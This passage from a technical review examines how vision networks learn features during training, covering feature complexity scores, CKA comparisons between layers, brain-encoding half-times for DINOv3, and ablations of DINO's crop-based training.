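The same map shows what happens when training goes wrong. Park and colleagues reduced it to two dimensions and measured how widely the neurons were spread over it using differential entropy, which can be negative and is higher when the neurons are more spread out.

| Model | Learning rate | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.01 (standard) | 1.10 at epoch 0, 1.90 at epoch 5, 2.06 at epoch 21, 2.09 at epoch 207 |
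| VGG16 | 0.05 | 1.89 at epoch 3, 1.48 at epoch 12, −1.80 at epochs 13 and 14 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.02 (standard is 0.004) | 1.83 at epoch 13, falling to 1.52 at epoch 16 |
| InceptionV3 | 1.5 (standard is 0.045) | 1.82 at epoch 4, 1.32 at epoch 70, 1.80 at epoch 100 |

In the well-trained VGG16, about 80% of the increase came in the first five epochs. With the higher learning rate, the network lost most of its variety of concepts within a few epochs and did not recover it in the next 40. Almost all the neurons in its last convolutional layer then responded mainly to backgrounds. In ConvNeXt, a newer CNN that borrows some ideas from ViTs, over 30% of the neurons in that layer also responded mainly to backgrounds. InceptionV3 kept more of its variety, and its accuracy recovered.

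Park and colleagues report that the damaged VGG16 detected only low-level concepts even before its accuracy reached zero. Object concepts therefore seem more fragile than simple ones, at least under this kind of damage, but that doesn't mean the network had learned the simple ones first.

They also conclude that concepts evolve more slowly in overfitted models, which do much better on their training images than on new ones. The evidence for this is mixed. As training accuracy rose from about 50% to 75%, neurons moved 39% less in an overfitted VGG16 than in a well-trained one, but only about 5% less in ConvNeXt. "More slowly" is also a little misleading, because these figures are distances per gain in accuracy, not per epoch.

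### How much computation a feature needs

Neither method measures how simple a feature is. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, using a ResNet50 that they trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs. They treated a feature as complex if the network needs many layers to make it readable.

They extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer, about five times its number of neurons. Like a sparse autoencoder, their method rebuilds the layer's activations from a long list of directions, but it allows only positive numbers in both the directions and the feature values. The network made the same prediction from the rebuilt activations as from the original ones for over 99% of images.

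The complexity score uses V-information. Ordinary mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, no matter how hard it is to work out. By that measure, an encrypted photograph contains as much information as the original. V-information counts only what a limited family of predictors, called V, can extract. For the linear probes that Fel and colleagues used, it has a simple form:

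V-information = Var(z) · R²

Here z is the value of the feature, Var(z) is how much it varies between images, and R² is the share of this variation that a probe can predict from a given layer. Fel and colleagues expect the variance to be about 1, in which case V-information is roughly the same as R². The complexity K is 1 minus the average V-information over the n layers:

K = 1 − (1/n) Σ V-information(layer → z)

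This invented example has four layers and two features with a variance of 1.

| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green grass | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Whiskers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A probe can read green grass almost from the start but whiskers only near the end, so grass has low complexity and whiskers have high complexity. Fel and colleagues treat features with a high K as complex in their appendix and results. At one point they write that a higher score means a more accessible feature, but that is true only of the average before they subtract it from 1.

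To interpret the scores, they grouped similar features and examined 30 of the groups. The simplest included grass, sky, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features related to people had medium complexity. Ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. This ranking only roughly follows the order from colours to objects, since watermarks count as simple and curves as complex.

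Simple and complex features also pass through the network differently. Fel and colleagues compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex using CKA, which scores how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same images. From about the third block, the residual connections already carried nearly all the information about the simple features. The complex features built up gradually, through both the residual connections and the layers' new computations. As in a ViT, colour information in the last layer may therefore have been carried over from a much earlier layer.

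### Complex features become available later

Fel and colleagues used the same idea to measure when a feature becomes available. They took the 10,000 features of the finished network and tested how well a linear probe could predict each one from the penultimate layer at every earlier epoch. The score Λ is then

Λ = 1 − (1/e) Σ V-information(penultimate layer at epoch i → z)

where the sum runs over all e epochs. A low Λ means that the feature was readable for most of training, while a high Λ means that it became readable late.

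Features that need more layers tend to become available later in training. The correlation between this complexity (K) and how late a feature becomes available (Λ) was close to 0.5, so complexity accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in Λ. Many complex features must have come relatively early, and many simple ones relatively late.

Some of this correlation may come from how the scores work. A feature that is noisy and hard to predict from any layer at any epoch will have a high K and a high Λ, and so will a feature that varies little, since both scores include its variance. According to *Representation biases* (2025), network activations also tend to favour the features learned first, although this doesn't explain the whole advantage of simple features. A feature could therefore look simple partly because the network learned it early.

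It is also doubtful that the network has to learn its simplest features. Fel and colleagues point out that a linear probe can read some colour features directly from the input. Such a feature would probably have a low Λ even if training had added nothing to it. Their result is therefore better evidence that whiskers come late than that the network learns colours early. The set also leaves out any feature that the network learned and later lost.

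Other studies also fit the idea that more specific concepts come later. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), the number of dense image clusters in a ResNet152's activations rose from 57 to 394 over 90 epochs, as images moved from large clusters to smaller ones. The sharpest changes came in the first epochs. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared CNNs after training and found that those trained more extensively had relatively more high-level concepts in their last layer. These results don't show when colours emerged.

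*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster way to follow named concepts. The method finds the direction for a concept by averaging the activations of images that show it, then subtracting the average over those images and a set of random ones combined. An image counts as showing the concept if its activations lie far enough in that direction. The method was on average 46 times faster than training a standard linear classifier for each concept, and it gave similar results.

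They applied the method to Broden concepts in four blocks of a ResNet50 during its training on ImageNet. The accuracy in separating images of a concept from random images rose during training and jumped when they cut the learning rate. Fel and colleagues cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 30, 60 and 80, so some of their features might have become readable at different times under a smoother schedule.

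### Important features become readable earlier

Features change in complexity during training, but not all in the same way. Fel and colleagues extracted a new set of 10,000 features at every epoch and calculated the complexity K of each. They also measured each feature's average contribution to the score of the predicted class, which they call its importance.

Important features were no simpler than the others at the end of the first epoch, but were clearly simpler by epoch 90. The average complexity of all the features rose quickly and then levelled off, while that of the most important 1% fell. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with the most useful features settling in the layers closest to the input. The complex features still matter as a group, since removing them lowered accuracy.

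Sedimentation is a natural reading of these results, but not the only one. Because the features come from a new set at each epoch, the top 100 at epoch 10 and the top 100 at epoch 90 may be different features. If the network first relies mostly on a feature with complexity 0.6 and later mostly on another with complexity 0.3, the complexity of its most important feature halves even though neither feature has changed.

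Fel and colleagues also note that K may overestimate complexity early in training, when the layers don't yet represent information in the form that best suits a linear probe. Some of the apparent simplification could therefore come from the measure. They add that common features tend to have higher importance, so the trend may partly reflect how often a feature occurs.

### Comparison with the movement in vision transformers

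Like Järve and colleagues, Fel and colleagues found a shift towards earlier layers, but the two studies differ in several ways.

| | ResNet50 (Fel and colleagues) | ViT-Tiny (Järve and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | All positions in the picture | CLS token only |
| Where the features come from | The penultimate layer | Each of the 12 blocks |
| Measure | How well a linear probe predicts a feature from each layer | How similarly a feature ranks the images at each block and epoch |
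| Features that shifted | The most important 1% | Many features, whatever their importance |
| Same features followed over time | No | Yes, by matching them |
| Learning rate | One reported for the whole network | Much lower in the early blocks |

The average complexity of features in the ResNet50 rose at first. This is compatible with a general movement towards earlier layers because the set of features being averaged changed during training. Old features could become readable in earlier layers while new, more complex ones raised the average. The ViT study followed individual features, so new ones did not affect its results in this way.

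"Movement" may also be the wrong word for what happens in both networks, because a feature can become readable in earlier blocks without leaving the later ones. Suppose that a feature is at first readable in blocks 9 to 12 of a 12-block network and later in training in blocks 5 to 12. Its complexity K falls from about 0.67 to 0.33, and the centre of the blocks where it is readable moves from 10.5 to 8.5, although it is still readable in blocks 9 to 12. The residual connections can carry it from the earlier blocks to the later ones. This fits the finding that, in the ViT, features found in the first block were spread over more blocks when they came from later in training.

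The ViT result has the advantage of following the same features, but the low learning rates in the early blocks could have caused some of the shift. Fel and colleagues report only one learning rate for the whole ResNet50, so this explanation is less likely to apply there. If sedimentation is real, features can become readable at earlier layers without lower learning rates in those layers. The low rates could still have enlarged or delayed the shift in the ViT.

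Fel and colleagues didn't test a ViT. They expect some of their findings to carry over because ViTs also have residual connections, but they note that the layers of ResNets and ViTs differ considerably. Their method would work on a ViT's patch tokens, which are the closest match to the positions in a CNN's feature map. Following one fixed set of features in both networks during training would show whether the important features themselves become simpler or the networks come to rely on simpler ones.

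## Comparing whole layers with each other and with brain recordings

Researchers can also compare whole layers during training, without extracting any features. They check whether a layer arranges images in the same way at two checkpoints, or how well its activations predict the human brain's responses to the same images. On small datasets, most blocks of a ViT change at the same time, while the layers of a CNN change at different times. A much larger ViT came to match the brain's early visual areas sooner than areas at the front of the brain. This fits the idea that models learn simple properties before complex ones. But neither method identifies any concept, and brain comparisons can change with small details of the analysis.

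### How centered kernel alignment works

Training can rearrange a layer's neurons, so matching them one by one across checkpoints may mean little. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compared how layers relate images to one another instead. They ran the same images through both layers and calculated, within each layer, how similar every pair of images was. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how well the two sets of similarities agree. Its most common version is

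CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the two layers' activations, with one row per image, one column per neuron, and each neuron's average subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The score runs from 0 (no relation) to 1 (the same arrangement, apart from rotation and overall size).

In this invented example, each layer has only one neuron.

| Picture | Layer A: "green" | Layer B: "plant" |
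|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 1 | 1 |
| Fern | 1 | 1 |
| Fire engine | 0 | 0 |
| Brick wall | 0 | 0 |
| Green car | 1 | 0 |
| Red maple | 0 | 1 |

On the first four pictures, the two neurons have identical values. Subtracting the average of 0.5 leaves 0.5 or −0.5 for each picture, so CKA is 1² / (1 × 1) = 1. The layers hold different features, but the difference doesn't show on these pictures. Adding the green car and the red maple lowers CKA to 0.5² / (1.5 × 1.5) = 0.11.

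Strong features can also hide differences between weaker ones. Suppose both layers encode brightness, but one also encodes dogs and the other cars. If the three properties are uncorrelated and brightness has three times the standard deviation of the other two, CKA is 81/82, or about 0.99.

CKA also ignores rotations of a layer's axes. This is useful for comparing checkpoints, since training may rotate the axes, but it means that CKA can't show whether single neurons match concepts. Rotating AlexNet's axes left it with detectors for far fewer concepts, yet the CKA between the original and rotated layers would be exactly 1.

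Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that CKA scores can be misleading. They compared a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 with one trained on the same photographs with random labels and one with random weights. The networks' early layers had fairly high CKA scores with each other, yet their filters looked completely different, and linear probes confirmed that the layers were not equally useful.

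The CKA score can also be low for layers with much the same content. Davari and colleagues shifted the activations of some of the images in a direction that didn't affect a linear classifier. The classifier still got over 90% of the images right, but CKA dropped to almost zero. They also retrained a network so that its first and last layers had a high CKA score, and its accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. They recommend using several measures together, though they don't conclude that CKA is useless.

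Another problem is that uncorrected CKA gives even unrelated layers a score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this baseline grows with the number of neurons relative to the number of images. With 512 images and two unrelated layers of 768 independent, equally variable neurons each, it is roughly 768 / (768 + 512) = 0.6. Real neurons are correlated, so the baseline is usually lower. Gröger and colleagues estimate it by repeatedly shuffling the order of the images in one layer, and count only the part of a score that exceeds what shuffling produces.

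### Layers of finished vision transformers look more alike

Raghu and colleagues used a version of CKA designed to reduce this bias. They compared every layer of a trained ViT with every other layer, and did the same for ResNets. The ResNets had distinct stages, with little similarity between early and late layers. The ViTs were much more uniform throughout.

They also found that the lowest quarter of the ViT's layers resembled roughly the lower half of the ResNet's, and the next third resembled the upper half. The ViT's last layers had no close match in the ResNet. So the ViT needed fewer layers to reach a similar arrangement of images, possibly because its early blocks can already combine information from the whole image.

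To test whether this access changes what the first block computes, Raghu and colleagues grouped its attention heads by how far across the image they attend. The most local heads were the most similar to early ResNet layers, and similarity fell steadily as the heads became more global. Global information therefore changes what the model computes from the first block onwards, although CKA can't show which features it adds.

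The uniformity of ViTs need not contradict the order from colours to classes, because much of the similarity between blocks comes from the running sum. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled only what each MLP adds to that sum.

Raghu and colleagues also found that, in the first half of the network, the residual connections carried the CLS token forward with relatively little change, while the blocks contributed more to the patch tokens. In the second half, this pattern reversed. The early blocks of ViT-Tiny may therefore have mainly changed the patch tokens, which Järve and colleagues didn't examine.

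### Blocks that change in step during training

In *How Do the Architecture and Optimizer Affect Representation Learning?*, Sharon and Dar (2024) used CKA to compare each layer with itself at different epochs. They trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Most runs lasted 4,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, continuing long after the networks could label almost every training image correctly.

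They distinguish three phases of training. The network first learns general features, then memorises unusual or wrongly labelled images. In the third phase, which starts once training error is below 0.1%, its layers can still change.

In the ViT, blocks 4 to 12 changed abruptly and simultaneously at the transitions between these phases. In the ResNet, the transitions were more gradual and their timing differed between layers. In the standard run on CIFAR-10, only the first convolutional layer and the output of the last group of layers clearly followed the phases.

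The link to the phases is partly circular, because Sharon and Dar marked the first transition by hand from the same CKA maps. But the blocks of the ViT changed together regardless of where the transition is marked. Scores inflated by the small batches of 512 test images probably don't explain this either, because Sharon and Dar found no significant difference when they used more images.

They attribute the synchrony to the strong residual connections of ViTs, which is plausible, although they didn't test it by removing the connections. If they are right, the synchrony would be less interesting, because the output of block 12 includes whatever block 4 added. A big change in block 4 can therefore appear in the output of every later block even if those blocks go on computing the same thing. Applying CKA to what each block adds, rather than to the running sum, would show whether the blocks learn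 at the same time.

Sharon and Dar used a second measure that takes the classes into account. At each sampled epoch, they trained a linear probe to predict the class from a layer's activations. They then checked how often the probes from two epochs agreed on 1.25 million artificial images, each made by mixing three training images.

The two measures gave different results for the first layer of the ResNet. The layer's CKA similarity to its random starting point stayed high, and with the Adam optimiser it even rose late in training. The agreement between probes varied much more, so the layer's usefulness for telling classes apart did change. A flat CKA curve in an early layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer has stopped learning, or that it never learned anything.

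### Why ViT-Tiny seemed to settle from the top down

In the study by Järve and colleagues, the features of deep blocks became stable before those of early blocks, which doesn't look like synchronised learning. But that study matched individual features in the CLS token, whereas CKA gives one score for the whole layer, which depends mostly on the layer's strongest directions. Those directions could change in all blocks at once while weaker features settle at different times.

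The studies also cover different parts of learning. ViT-Tiny was trained on about 1.3 million images, 300 times each, while Sharon and Dar's ViT was trained on 50,000 images, up to 4,000 times each. The transitions in Sharon and Dar's ViT relate to memorisation and perfect fitting. A ViT presumably learns most of its colours, textures and objects before that, in the first phase, and synchronised transitions at the end of this phase don't show the order in which it learns them.

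ViT-Tiny's unequal learning rates may also have contributed to its top-down order. Sharon and Dar report a single rate for their whole network, and its deep blocks did not visibly settle first. This is only weak evidence that the unequal rates mattered, because the model size, the images and the measure also differed.

### Matching checkpoints to the brain

Researchers can compare a model's activations with brain recordings, which serve as an independent reference for what the model has learned. Signals from the eyes reach the cortex at V1, an area at the back of the head where many neurons respond to edges at a particular angle. Later areas respond to more complex things, such as objects and faces. If a model's activations predict activity in V1 early in training, but predict activity in later areas only after much more training, that suggests the model learned simple properties first.

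Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, tested this with DINOv3, a self-supervised ViT. They followed its largest version (40 blocks, 7 billion parameters) through training. The brain data came from two public collections. In one, eight people each viewed 10,000 photographs during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which locates activity precisely but is slow. In the other, four people viewed 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which times activity precisely but locates it less precisely.

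For each checkpoint, they looked for the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Here X contains the model's activations for a set of images, Y contains the brain's responses to the same images, and λ penalises large weights. They then used W to predict the responses to images left out of the fit. The encoding score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual responses. Two further scores measure whether the model's layers follow the same order as the brain's areas and responses:

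| Score | What it measures | Final value | Half-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | How well activations predict brain responses | 0.09 on average, 0.45 at the best location | 2% of training |
| Spatial | Whether deeper layers best predict areas farther from V1 | About 0.4 | 4% |
| Temporal | Whether deeper layers best predict later responses | 0.96 in the text, 0.84 in a figure caption | 0.7% |

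The half-time is the point in training where a score reaches half its final value. Even 2% of this run is about 800 million images. The whole ViT-Tiny run, at about 390 million images including repeats, would fit into the first 1%. A typical colour or edge feature might emerge long before any of these half-times.

The half-times also differed between brain areas. V1 and its neighbour V2 reached half their final encoding scores sooner than areas in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Across the areas studied, half-time correlated with distance from V1 (0.91). In the MEG data, half-time correlated with how late a response occurred (0.84). The model came to predict responses in the first 200 milliseconds earlier in training than those after 1.5 seconds.

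A separate experiment supports the idea that the match with early areas reflects simple properties. Raugel and colleagues trained three more models, each on 10 million images of one kind: everyday photographs, satellite images, or microscope images of cells. All three kinds of training improved the brain scores, although everyday photographs worked best, even for V1. A model can therefore become somewhat more brain-like without seeing everyday objects such as dogs or chairs. They suggest that low-level statistics shared by all these images are enough for the early representations to start forming.

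In a follow-up, *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026) trained a small DINOv3 from scratch. During training, its match with the brain also spread towards higher areas and later responses. The order is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one very large model, though both models belong to the same family.

### The head start of an untrained network

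The order of the half-times may exaggerate the differences in learning. The average encoding score was already 0.03 before training, a third of its final value of 0.09. The model therefore reached its half-time, at a score of 0.045, after only a quarter of its total improvement.

If this head start is larger in V1 than in the prefrontal cortex, it could create the order by itself. Suppose the score for V1 rises from 0.20 to 0.40 and the score for a prefrontal area rises from 0 to 0.10, with both scores always completing the same share of their rise at the same time. The V1 score is already at half its final value before the first training step, while the prefrontal score reaches half only after completing half its rise. The half-times would differ even though the model learned to match both areas at the same pace.

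Measuring the half-time from each area's untrained score would easily correct for this. If the order then disappeared, the results would show that a random network already passes on the simple properties that predict V1, not that training adds them first.

A match with a brain area also doesn't show which concept a model has learned. V1 responds to contrast, brightness and colour as well as to edges, and a better prediction of its activity could come from any of them. The prefrontal cortex is even harder to interpret because the people in the fMRI study had to recognise pictures they had seen before, so some of its activity may have reflected memory rather than what was in the picture. Raugel and colleagues acknowledge that distance from V1 is only a rough measure of how complex an area's responses are.

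They also compared the half-times with properties of the cortex. The areas that the model matched last tend to be those that expand most between infancy and adulthood (a correlation of 0.88) and contain the least myelin (−0.85), the insulation that speeds up nerve signals. These correlations don't establish that the model develops as a child does, because all the brain data came from adults. The properties also vary across the cortex in similar ways, so the correlations are probably not independent evidence. The follow-up study also found that the learning signals inside DINOv3 don't follow the order in the brain that the researchers would expect if the brain learned in the same way. They conclude that models and brains can share representations without learning them in the same way.

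### Brain scores during the training of convolutional networks

In *Alignment between Brains and AI*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used CKA to compare over 600 vision and language models with fMRI recordings. Their finished models included vision transformers, but the vision models they followed through training were MixNets, a family of CNNs. Brain alignment reached about 85% of its maximum after 20% of the training images. ImageNet accuracy only began to improve after about 5% of the images and then rose more slowly than alignment.

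Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards good performance, but the timing alone can't show that. A network can arrange images sensibly before its classifier has learned to label them, whether or not the arrangement has anything to do with brains. An untrained network's score may also account for part of the 85%.

Their results provide little evidence about whether simple properties emerge first. Alignment rose in all layers of the MixNets, and the deeper layers ended up with the highest scores. The ranking of brain areas also depends on a setting of the similarity measure, so it is not a fixed property of the model. Shen and colleagues used a form of CKA in which one parameter controls whether the score focuses on very similar images or on broader similarities. As they raised this parameter, the relative score of V1 fell and the relative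 scores of several areas linked to memory and emotion rose. They think this reflects how the brain represents information at different scales.

Some small CNNs seem to become less like V1 as they learn, apparently the opposite of what happened in DINOv3. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compared such networks with fMRI recordings at eight checkpoints over 40 epochs of training on CIFAR-10, and found that alignment with early visual areas fell quickly.

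The result may depend on the size of the test images. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, examined similar networks, trained on images 32 pixels wide. The method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), resembles CKA: it calculates how different each pair of images is for the model and for the brain, then correlates the two sets of differences. These were the scores for V1:

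| Width of the test images | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| 224 pixels | 0.053 | 0.023 |

Training seems not to lower the score at 32 pixels, but to lower it a lot at 224 pixels, the size used in the study with eight checkpoints. However, this explanation depends on how the networks are compared. In a later revision, Leutenegger reports that after rescaling all neurons to vary equally, the trained network scores 0.011 higher than the untrained one at 224 pixels, and the effect of image size nearly disappears. With another measure of distance, the untrained network stays ahead at every size.

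In that study, describing each picture only by its average brightness gave a score of 0.054 for V1, as high as any in the table. A good V1 score on this test therefore need not mean that a network has learned edges, or anything else. The result for LOC, a brain area that responds to objects, was more reliable. The trained network scored slightly higher than the untrained one at both image sizes, and still did after the rescaling.

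The conflict with DINOv3 may also come from the methods. RSA gives more weight to whatever varies most in a layer, while the encoding score is based on newly fitted weights, which can pick out weaker information. During training, a network could keep everything that predicts V1 while other features grow stronger. This would lower its RSA score but not its encoding score. The loss of angle-selective neurons in the deep blocks of a CLIP model may be a similar case.

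### How much a better brain score means

Fitted weights make the encoding score more sensitive, but they also let a poor model fit the data well. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested this by replacing the brain with artificial networks of known design and checking whether linear encoding and CKA could identify the right network from its activations. Success varied a lot, even though these activations were much less noisy than real brain data would be.

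Comparing models with human behaviour poses a similar problem. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), researchers used known models to simulate people's choices, then tried to identify which model had produced them. With flexible linear fits, they were right less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated choices. One reason was that the models' features differed in their number of effective dimensions. That number can also change during training, so an encoding score might rise partly because the fit has more dimensions to use, rather than because the features have become more like the brain's.

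Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, examined Brain-Score, a popular benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. They found that a good part of the models' success in predicting recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, an area associated with recognising objects, came from the backgrounds of the images rather than the objects. A model that learned about backgrounds early could therefore appear to have learned about objects.

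*Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* goes further and argues that researchers have been optimising a proxy without agreeing on what makes a model good. On this view, the scores largely reflect which features suit linear regression. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) is less pessimistic. It fits models to brains with the kind of mapping that aligns the same brain area in different subjects, and concludes that predicting brain activity well and identifying the right mechanism need not conflict.

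Some of these problems matter less when researchers compare checkpoints of a single model. For example, Gröger and colleagues point out that choosing the best of many layers inflates the score more in deeper models, but all DINOv3 checkpoints have the same depth. They also have the same number of neurons and are compared with the same brain data. The remaining problem is that a brain area is not a concept. The most direct solution would be to apply Raugel and colleagues' method to images with labelled colours, textures and objects. Researchers could fit the same kind of linear map from each checkpoint to these labels, measure the half-times from the untrained scores, and see whether "green" emerges before "dog".

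## Retraining self-supervised models with one component changed

Self-supervised ViTs learn to distinguish objects and their parts without labels. To find out which part of training causes this, researchers retrain a model with one component removed or replaced. In the DINO family, the most important component seems to be the task of giving similar outputs for two large, overlapping crops of the same photograph. Such experiments explain a finished model's abilities, but not the order in which it learned them. Checkpoints from long training runs reveal some of the timing. They show, for example, that in very large models, patch tokens can get worse at telling regions apart while classification is still improving.

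### How DINO and DINOv2 learn from crops

DINO's training code takes two global crops from each photograph, which by default cover 32–100% of the picture, and several local crops (usually eight), which cover 5–32%. It also changes the colours of the crops and blurs some of them. The student receives all the crops, while the teacher receives only the global ones.

Each network turns its CLS token into a long list of probabilities. The entries have no fixed meaning, unlike the classes in supervised training. As Scardecchia explains, the student minimises

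loss = Σ H(P_teacher(x), P_student(x′))

where x is a global crop, x′ is any other crop of the same photograph, and the sum runs over all such pairs. H is the cross-entropy, −Σ q · log p, for teacher probabilities q and student probabilities p. If the teacher's output is (0.9, 0.1), a student with (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.69, while one that agrees exactly has a loss of 0.33. Ten crops give 18 pairs, of which only two compare one global crop with the other.

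The loss would also be low if both networks gave the same confident output for every photograph. DINO prevents this by subtracting the teacher's average output and sharpening the result.

DINOv2 adds a second loss, called iBOT, for the patch tokens. iBOT hides some patches of the student's global crops, gives the teacher the complete crops, and trains the student to predict the teacher's output for each hidden patch. Unlike MAE's pixel targets, these outputs come from a network that is still learning, so they need not encode exact colours.

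### Object outlines are not unique to DINO

Caron and colleagues found in 2021 that the attention of DINO's CLS token in the last block traces the outlines of objects. Object outlines were less clear in supervised ViTs and CNNs, which suggested that self-supervised training was responsible.

*Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2023) measured how well the CLS token's attention overlapped with the object's true outline in every block of six base-size ViTs, using the best head in each block. In all six models, the overlap stopped improving at around blocks 3–6. MAE, MoCo and BEiT, which are also self-supervised, did about as well as DINO. In the supervised model and CLIP, the overlap fell around the middle of the network, where attention changed to sparse, repeating patterns. Supervised ViTs therefore also separate objects from backgrounds, but this is hard to see in their last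 block.

MAE doesn't compare crops at all, so object outlines can't depend on DINO's crops. Other abilities varied more with the training task. Walmer and colleagues tested how well the CLS token identified the class of an image by comparing it with labelled images. They also tested part matching: given a point such as a cat's left ear, the model has to find the same part on another cat by looking for the most similar patch. These are the scores at each model's best block:

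| Model | Training task | Class accuracy | Parts matched | Best block for parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Predicting labels | 84% | 29% | 9 |
| CLIP | Matching images with text | 76% | 31% | 8 |
| DINO | Matching crops | 76% | 28% | 9 |
| MoCo | Matching crops and telling images apart | 72% | 26% | 9 |
| MAE | Rebuilding hidden pixels | 45% | 23% | 11 |
| BEiT | Predicting codes for hidden patches | 27% | 24% | 8 |

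Class accuracy varied much more than part matching. For every model except BEiT, class accuracy was highest in block 12, while part matching peaked earlier. This fits the pattern of earlier layers representing parts and later layers representing classes. But the models were trained on different images as well as different tasks, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

### Removing one component at a time

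In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) trained the same network, a ViT-L/16 with 24 blocks, on the same ImageNet-1k images for 100 epochs each time. They tested part matching on pairs of photographs from 18 object categories and scored it by PCK (percentage of correct keypoints). A match counts as correct if its distance from the true point is at most a tenth of the height or width, whichever is larger.

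| Training recipe | Class accuracy | PCK |
|---|---|---|
| Full DINOv2 (DINO and iBOT losses, 2 global and 8 local crops) | 80.4 | 42.5 |
| Both losses, 2 global crops | 72.9 | 36.8 |
| DINO loss, 2 global and 8 local crops | 79.1 | 32.0 |
| DINO loss, 2 global crops | 72.4 | 31.2 |
| DINO loss, 4 colour variants of one crop | 22.4 | 20.1 |
| DINO loss, 1 global and 8 local crops | 47.0 | 10.6 |
| DINO loss, crops from different images of one class | 31.0 | 7.3 |
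| iBOT loss, 2 global crops | 1.8 | 6.8 |

A model trained with only two global crops and the DINO loss reaches a PCK of 31.2, about three quarters of the full recipe's score. Sunagad and colleagues conclude that comparing large crops of the same image creates the structure and that iBOT only refines it.

That conclusion fits most of the table, but local crops matter more than Sunagad and colleagues suggest. Local crops add only 0.8 points to PCK with the DINO loss alone but 5.7 points when iBOT is added, so the two seem to reinforce each other. The 0.8 points may also be noise, since the recipe with two global crops varied by more than that when they retrained it at half the learning rate, scoring 30.0 instead of 31.2.

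The recipe with four colour variants keeps almost two thirds of the PCK of the recipe with two global crops. Showing the object in different positions therefore matters, but some part matching develops without it. The recipe with one global crop scores only 10.6, even though its local crops also show the object in different positions. The benefit seems to come from comparing two views that both show a large part of the same scene.

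The experiment with different images is harder to interpret. It used two crops from each of two photographs, so if the loss compared all four crops, a third of the comparisons were still between crops of the same photograph. The model also classified badly, even though its training paired photographs by class, so its training may have had a more general problem. The supervised ViT in *Teaching Matters*, trained on class labels, learned to match parts without being trained to match crops of the same photograph. Matching crops of one image is therefore not necessary for ViTs in general, though it may be for DINO. Sunagad and colleagues also limit their conclusions to DINO-style training.

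With iBOT alone, no loss acts directly on the CLS token, so the low PCK is better evidence of the failure than the class accuracy. The failure may occur because patch prediction encourages the network to encode position. In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) clustered the queries, keys, values and tokens of several ViTs. In models trained to predict hidden patches, including MAE and DINOv2, keys and queries often clustered by position. For example, MAE's keys for the bottom-left corners of different photographs fell into the same cluster. In DINO, the clusters depended much more on what the patches showed.

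Sunagad and colleagues don't report a score for an untrained ViT, so it is unclear whether the PCKs of 6.8 and 7.3 reflect any learning.

### Why classification and part matching come apart

Class accuracy depends on the CLS token and PCK on the patch tokens. The two scores are also highest with different crops. Sunagad and colleagues trained models with two crops of a fixed size, which they varied between models. The second column below gives a rough minimum for the share of each crop's area that overlaps the other, assuming square crops from a square picture.

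| Share of picture in each crop | Minimum overlap | Class accuracy | PCK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0% | 56.3 | 17.6 |
| 40% | 18% | 70.0 | 29.3 |
| 60% | 50% | 68.5 | 31.2 |
| 84% | 83% | 54.5 | 28.8 |

Two smaller crops may show a dog's head and its tail. The student can then match the teacher only by using what the crops share, such as belonging to a dog, and learning these shared features helps with classification. Two larger crops usually show many of the same parts in different positions, so it helps the network to recognise a part wherever it appears. If the crops are nearly identical, the task is too easy and the network learns little.

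This explanation is plausible, but the two abilities conflict only mildly. Going from 40% to 60% lowers class accuracy by 1.4 points and raises PCK by 1.9 points. Sunagad and colleagues also found that part matching predicts performance on tasks such as segmentation and tracking better than class accuracy does. Depth estimation was an exception in the experiment with fixed crop sizes, where it worked best with crops covering 32% of the picture.

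### Causes are not an order of learning

Class accuracy and part matching both develop with two global crops, but these experiments don't show which develops first. They also don't show whether an essential component is needed throughout training or only in the first few epochs.

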